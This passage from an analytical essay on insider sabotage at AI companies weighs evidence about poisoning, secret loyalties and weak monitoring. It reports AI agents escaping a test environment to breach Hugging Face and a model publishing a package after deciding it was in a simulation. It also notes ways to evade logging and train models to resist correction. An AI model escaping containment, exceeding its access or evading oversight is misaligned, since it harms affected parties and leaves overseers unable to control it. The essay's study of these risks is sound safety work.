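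The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. It too defines these incidents by the harm they cause, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading American developers have signed, asks for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Insider tampering could plausibly count as such a breach. But the AI Office has to protect confidential information, so it might know of a case long before the public does.

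An incident in July 2026 showed how much disclosure can depend on outsiders. During an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report it. No human insider was responsible for the breach. Hugging Face, as an outside victim, had its own reasons to disclose it, but when an insider tampers with an unreleased model, there may be no outside victim to do so.

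### Whether a known case would leak

Staff at AI companies often tell reporters about unreleased models and internal disputes, so some argue that news of a caught saboteur would have leaked too. The ByteDance case supports this argument, because many engineers knew about it and rumours appeared online within months of Tian Keyu's dismissal.

But a case can leak only if someone knows about it, and a leak is more likely when more people know. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of leaking the case in a given year, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance of a leak that year is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If three know, it is 14%. If the company has not recognised the sabotage, the saboteur is the only person who could leak it.

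People who know of misconduct often keep quiet, too. Hanssen's wife caught him with a Soviet message in 1981, and he says he confessed to a priest within days, but he was able to resume spying four years later. In the surveys that Fanelli combined, about 14% of scientists knew of a colleague who had falsified data, yet people rarely reported such cases. Leaks can be incomplete. ByteDance's engineers did not publish their full account until two years after Tian's dismissal.

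The lack of leaks is fairly good evidence that AI companies are not hiding many cases as disruptive as ByteDance's. It is much weaker evidence about backdoors, because even if every known case leaked, the public would learn only what the security team already knows. With the invented backdoor figures used earlier, the illustrative 5,000 person-years would then count as 200 for the public instead of 80.

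## Few attempts, strong defences or weak monitoring

A company's security team may have seen no sabotage because insiders seldom try it, because the company's defences stop them, or because monitoring misses their attempts. Only the second explanation reflects well on the company's security.

A lab can easily choose the explanation that flatters it. The Washington Times (2024) reported on an inquiry by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies and had interviewed people at several leading AI companies. Gladstone had heard that a security official at one company was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model had appeared that resembled the company's own. The newspaper got the story third-hand, and Gladstone did not name the company. But the official's reasoning was clearly poor, because a thief could use a stolen model in private.

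### Blocked and successful attempts

The sabotage rate counts only acts that took place. To judge a company's defences, we also need to consider attempts that failed.

Suppose insiders make N attempts on average, and the defences block a share s of them. The security team recognises 80% of blocked attempts but only 20% of successful ones (both figures are invented). Blocked attempts should be easier to see, because a reviewer or an access control has already reacted to them. The expected number of attempts that the team sees is then:

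N × (0.8s + 0.2(1 − s))

If N is 5 and the defences block 90% of attempts, the team would see 3.7 attempts on average, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−3.7), or 2.5%. If the defences block only 10%, the team would see 1.3 on average, and the chance of seeing none is 27%. Seeing no attempts is about 11 times as likely with weak defences as with strong ones, because a company that stops most attempts should have seen some of the failed ones.

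| Expected attempts | Chance of silence if defences block 90% | Chance of silence if defences block 10% | Ratio in favour of weak defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 27% | 11 |
| 1 | 48% | 77% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 88% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 97% | 1.05 |

The ratio is large only if attempts are common. Five attempts in the illustrative 5,000 person-years would be ten times the rate of possibly deliberate damage at American nuclear plants in the 1970s. At the nuclear rate, the expected number of attempts is 0.5, and observing no sabotage barely helps distinguish strong defences from weak ones. If the expected number is 0.1, observing no sabotage is likely whether defences are strong or weak.

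A security team will usually be unsure how many attempts to expect and how strong its defences are. Suppose it considers 5 and 0.1 expected attempts equally likely, and is equally split between defences that block 90% of attempts and defences that block 10%. After five years of silence, the probability that attempts are rare rises from 50% to 86%, while the probability that the defences are strong falls from 50% to 43%.

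There is still a 12% chance that attempts are common and defences are weak. That combination accounts for more than 90% of the successful sabotage the team should expect to have missed.

### When the result weakens or reverses

The 11-to-1 ratio depends on the team recognising blocked attempts more often than successful ones. It may not, because access controls refuse honest staff every day and reviewers constantly reject bad code, so a blocked attempt can look like an ordinary mistake. If the team sees 80% of blocked attempts but recognises only a quarter of those as deliberate, it recognises 20% of blocked attempts, the same share as for successful ones. The team is then equally likely to recognise no sabotage whether defences are strong or weak.

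Some defences also prevent sabotage without leaving anything to observe. An engineer who learns that a second person must approve every change to a dataset may give up before doing anything suspicious. If the team recognises only 10% of blocked attempts, observing no sabotage attempts favours strong defences by about 1.5 to 1.

The five attempts may also not be independent. If they all belong to one campaign, which the team discovers or misses as a whole, the ratio falls from 11 to 1.6.

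A company with good defences probably has good monitoring too, so it should also recognise more of the attempts that succeed. Including this makes the result stronger. Suppose a strong company recognises 80% of blocked attempts and 50% of successful ones, while a weak company recognises 50% and 10%. With five expected attempts, the weak company is then about 23 times as likely to recognise none.

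### If companies keep blocked attempts private

Outsiders cannot use the 11-to-1 ratio, because companies have little reason to announce an attempt that failed. The public heard about the recorder hidden at OpenAI because prosecutors brought a charge. If a reviewer stopped a suspicious change to training data, the company could dismiss whoever made it and say nothing.

Suppose companies disclose 5% of the blocked attempts they recognise and 40% of the successful ones. The public then learns of 4% of all blocked attempts and 8% of all successful ones. With five expected attempts, the chance of public silence is 80% if defences are strong and 68% if they are weak. Silence is now slight evidence of strong defences, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If companies never disclosed blocked attempts, the ratio would be 1.4.

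The same five years could therefore worry a security team and mildly reassure the public. The team has the better evidence, so a company that points to its clean record should say whether it knows of any failed attempts.

Companies could give these figures to a regulator without publishing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report on insider threats in a confidential annex, because details of the defences could help a malicious insider. The annex would give the approximate number of people at each level of access, the number flagged as possible risks, and any breaches of security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm. A regulator could use the access numbers to estimate exposure, and the flags and breaches to help determine whether the company had seen nothing or had stopped several people.

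### Why attempts may be rare

Fear of punishment probably prevents some sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as "moderately likely" to attack an AI model's integrity, less likely than foreign states, partly because insiders risk prosecution. But they point out that the law is uncertain. American espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but as far as they know, no court has decided whether the main computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them.

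A higher chance of detection deters sabotage by raising the gain needed to make it worthwhile. Suppose a saboteur gains G if nobody finds out and loses L if somebody does, and thinks the chance of discovery is p. Sabotage is worth the risk if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. The gain has to exceed a quarter of the loss if p is 0.2, and four times the loss if p is 0.8.

Deterrence depends on how likely insiders think they are to be caught, rather than on the actual chance. Even excellent monitoring won't deter people who don't know about it, and years without a publicised case may convince some staff that nobody is looking. Deterrence also works poorly on people who expect to gain an enormous amount, such as an executive who could use a secret loyalty to gain political power, or to lose little, such as an agent whose government will shelter them.

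Deterrence also changes what we can infer about defences from silence. If strong defences discourage nine in ten attempts, leaving 0.5 attempts instead of 5, the chance of silence at the company with strong defences rises from 2.5% to 69%. Silence is then about 2.5 times as likely with strong defences as with weak ones. It would be equally likely with either if strong defences deterred about 65% of attempts.

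Staff who object to what their company is doing also have better options than sabotage. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and publicly criticised the company's priorities. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks. Companies can make speaking up easier. In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded policy for reporting breaches of its safety rules, which gives staff more ways to report and lets them ask informally about a possible breach.

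These outlets probably reduce sabotage by people acting on principle, but they do nothing about a recruited agent, who has good reason to stay and appear content. Resignations may even leave a company with fewer people willing to question a suspicious order. Objectors may also decide that resigning is not enough if they come to believe a disaster is only months away.

### What the published security standards cover

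Companies' own documents are better evidence about their defences than the absence of observed sabotage. Anthropic's are unusually specific. Its ASL-3 security standard addresses theft of model weights, not tampering. As of May 2025, Anthropic's policy covered threats from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process weights, as well as untargeted hacking by states. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", who are defined by their access to those systems rather than their skill. A junior researcher with the right permissions qualifies, so the exclusion applies to many of the people best placed to tamper with a model.

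Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic based its case for the wider exclusion on the two harms the standard was meant to prevent. One was catastrophic misuse by large numbers of people, who would be more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. The other was AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which generally requires no theft. Anthropic also argued that few employees could steal the weights.

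Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under the standard, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Critics complained that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic's reasons, sound or not, apply to theft. The small number of capable employees is much less reassuring about sabotage, because a single insider could put a secret loyalty into a model that millions of people use.

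In February 2026 Anthropic still excluded these insiders. It said in its risk report that defending against them and the most capable state hackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

The excluded insiders still face some controls. According to Anthropic's report, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights, staff devices run only approved software, and an automated system looks for unusual patterns in the company's security logs. Some other controls protect against theft but not sabotage. Limits on outgoing data make copying a model of several terabytes slow and conspicuous, but they don't hinder someone who adds 250 poisoned documents to a dataset, because that sends nothing out.

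Decoys are also better suited to catching thieves than saboteurs. In 2024 Anthropic described non-binding plans to set traps, including fake model weights. An honest employee has no reason to open a decoy, so it can expose a thief with few false alarms. But a saboteur wants to change the real model and might never open the decoy. The plans also included mandatory code review and simulated insider attacks, which would be more useful against sabotage.

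Other companies have made broader but vaguer commitments. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's framework, which says safeguards must be robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". The passage they cite from Google DeepMind's framework concerns models that might undermine human control, rather than human insiders. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models. California and New York require companies to publish a plan and follow it, but set no minimum standard for the plan.

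A company that makes a broad promise, without Anthropic's exclusion, may not have stronger defences. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". If that is right, no company's clean record can be due to defences that would stop an insider with the strongest state backing.

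### Outside tests and unnoticed lapses

Gladstone's 2024 inquiry was one of the few outside assessments to cover several AI companies. Its investigators described minimal security measures, including staff who worked on their laptops in coffee shops, and thought smaller companies were much worse. Gladstone kept its sources anonymous and did not link problems to particular companies, so outsiders cannot check the findings or tell which companies had which problems. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously. Most companies have grown and changed a great deal since then, so the inquiry is weak evidence of how good their defences are in late 2026.

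More recently, in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its filters against dangerous misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's review of the company's report. Nobody is known to have caused the gap on purpose. But if a safety system could fail for that long when nobody was hiding the failure, a saboteur who quietly disabled one might go undetected for at least as long.

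In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, tested some of Anthropic's systems without being asked. It said its AI agents had found ways into the company's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). According to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026), they got in through other companies' software. The agents reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages.

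Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access that day. Anthropic said the agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

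Cathedral and Anthropic both have a motive to slant their accounts. Cathedral is a security start-up, so it benefits from a dramatic break-in. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Cathedral has ties to DOGE, the government cost-cutting office that Musk once led. Musk's AI company competes with Anthropic. Anthropic would like customers to believe that the damage was small.

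The intrusion provides little direct evidence about sabotage, because Cathedral's agents came from outside and reached business systems, which a well-designed network keeps apart from training. But it is a rare observation of detection in practice, and the phrase "some of the activity" suggests that the monitoring missed the rest. The stolen salaries and private messages could also help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to try to recruit, by showing who is underpaid, overlooked or angry.

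### Whether attackers are waiting

Even a perfect record of the past would not be enough to determine the future risk if the most dangerous attackers have not tried yet. Banerjee argues that they have good reason to wait.

Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty planted in a chatbot might only slant some answers, but one that an AI could pass on to its successors might last until the models were powerful enough to be worth using. He also expects planting a loyalty to become easier. He thinks the work is probably too difficult for a lone researcher today, but an attacker with access to an automated AI researcher could tell it to do most of the work.

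Later training could also undo an early attack. If someone plants a loyalty in a model nine months into a year of training, the last three months may remove it. To prevent this, the attacker would also have to train the model to resist correction, which means more work and more chances of being discovered. Banerjee therefore expects attackers to wait until AI can automate AI research.

If he is right, the record so far contains almost no trials of the attack he fears most. Suppose detection is perfect and the sabotage rate rises fivefold once AI research is automated. The illustrative record's upper bound would then rise from 6 to 30 acts per 10,000 person-years, and the expected total for the 1,000 insiders could be as high as three acts in the next year. Earlier years without observed sabotage, however many there were, could not show whether the increase would be fivefold or fiftyfold.

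The absence of observed sabotage may not last much longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, because models had outgrown the company's best tests. Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to try to damage a rival's models while AI was not yet central to military power, but they expected that to change.

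The argument does not apply to every insider. An angry employee has no reason to wait for a technical milestone, and an insider who delays may lose their job or their access. A state that plans to act later still has to place people in advance, and Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at leading companies by the time AI research is automated. Recruitment could therefore be well under way during years without sabotage, and counterintelligence could find these people before they tamper with a model.

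As AI takes over research, fewer people may have access, but each could do more damage. Banerjee worries most about states and company leaders, partly because executives' jobs will be among the last to disappear. The risk could then look smaller because there are fewer insiders, just as it becomes concentrated in the people companies find hardest to check.

### The defenders' advantages

Banerjee also thinks that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than AI systems that develop bad goals by accident. One reason is that defenders who know how someone might plant a loyalty can plant one in a test model and study the traces it leaves. Attackers will also want to check that the loyalty works, and defenders might find the same check. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since defenders may know how to plant a loyalty without knowing how to find one.

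His most practical suggestion is to monitor what people ask automated researchers to do. An attacker who relies on one has to give it instructions, probably in ordinary language, and these may be much easier to understand than the work of a very capable AI. But the defence depends on complete logs. In February 2026 Anthropic had automated monitoring of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, but a "fairly small minority" had opted out, for instance because they handled private user data. An attacker could also split the job into requests that each look innocent, and an executive might be able to switch the logging off.

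Companies could also use one another's models as checks, because an attacker who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted them all. This works only while several companies have models of similar ability. Banerjee himself thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead.

Catching an attacker once can end that person's access for good, whereas retraining a model that went wrong by accident may produce the same fault again. States are harder to shut out because they can recruit somebody else. Banerjee's suggested tests for loyalty to particular people could start with the high-priority candidates, such as company leaders and senior officials of hostile states. He counts about 25 of them.

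These advantages depend on monitoring and logging that Banerjee is not confident companies have built. If companies do build both before attackers stop waiting, the next few years without observed sabotage could be better evidence of safety than the last few, because each attempt would be more likely to be discovered.

### AI agents with insiders' access

Software agents now write code, run experiments and handle training data, which is some of the work that gives human insiders opportunities for sabotage. Apollo Research, which compares AI models to human insiders, notes that most insider-risk rules at US government agencies refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover AI. The record of human staff at AI companies doesn't cover AI agents either, because a year of honest work by an engineer is not evidence about the agents working under that engineer's account.

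Counting agents as extra people would not fix this, because copies of one model are not independent. If one copy has a secret loyalty, they all do. If each of the 1,000 insiders ran five copies all year, the copies would add 5,000 agent-years, as much exposure as the people accumulated in five years, but a year without sabotage from all of them may be closer to one trial than to 5,000. Every new model also starts with no record of its own.

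According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the company's models were involved in several security incidents, the earliest of which took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. In one incident, a model reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

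According to the letter, Anthropic might never have found the incidents by itself. That is a critic's inference, but Anthropic has conceded that its checks before release had not warned it that the models had a problem this severe. The actions were fairly overt and were recorded in transcripts the company already had. As with the ByteDance sabotage, the evidence existed for months before anyone looked at it in the right way.

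Anthropic had described the limits of its follow-up in February. Its staff put more effort into major problems and were less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. The company expected these investigations to catch blatant misbehaviour by a model, but not to reliably catch subtle misbehaviour without a "smoking gun". It had not measured how well the investigations worked.

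Agents may also make human sabotage harder to recognise. If an engineer tells an agent to weaken a safety test, the log may record only the agent's bad change. Investigators used to agents making mistakes could retrain the model and never question the engineer.
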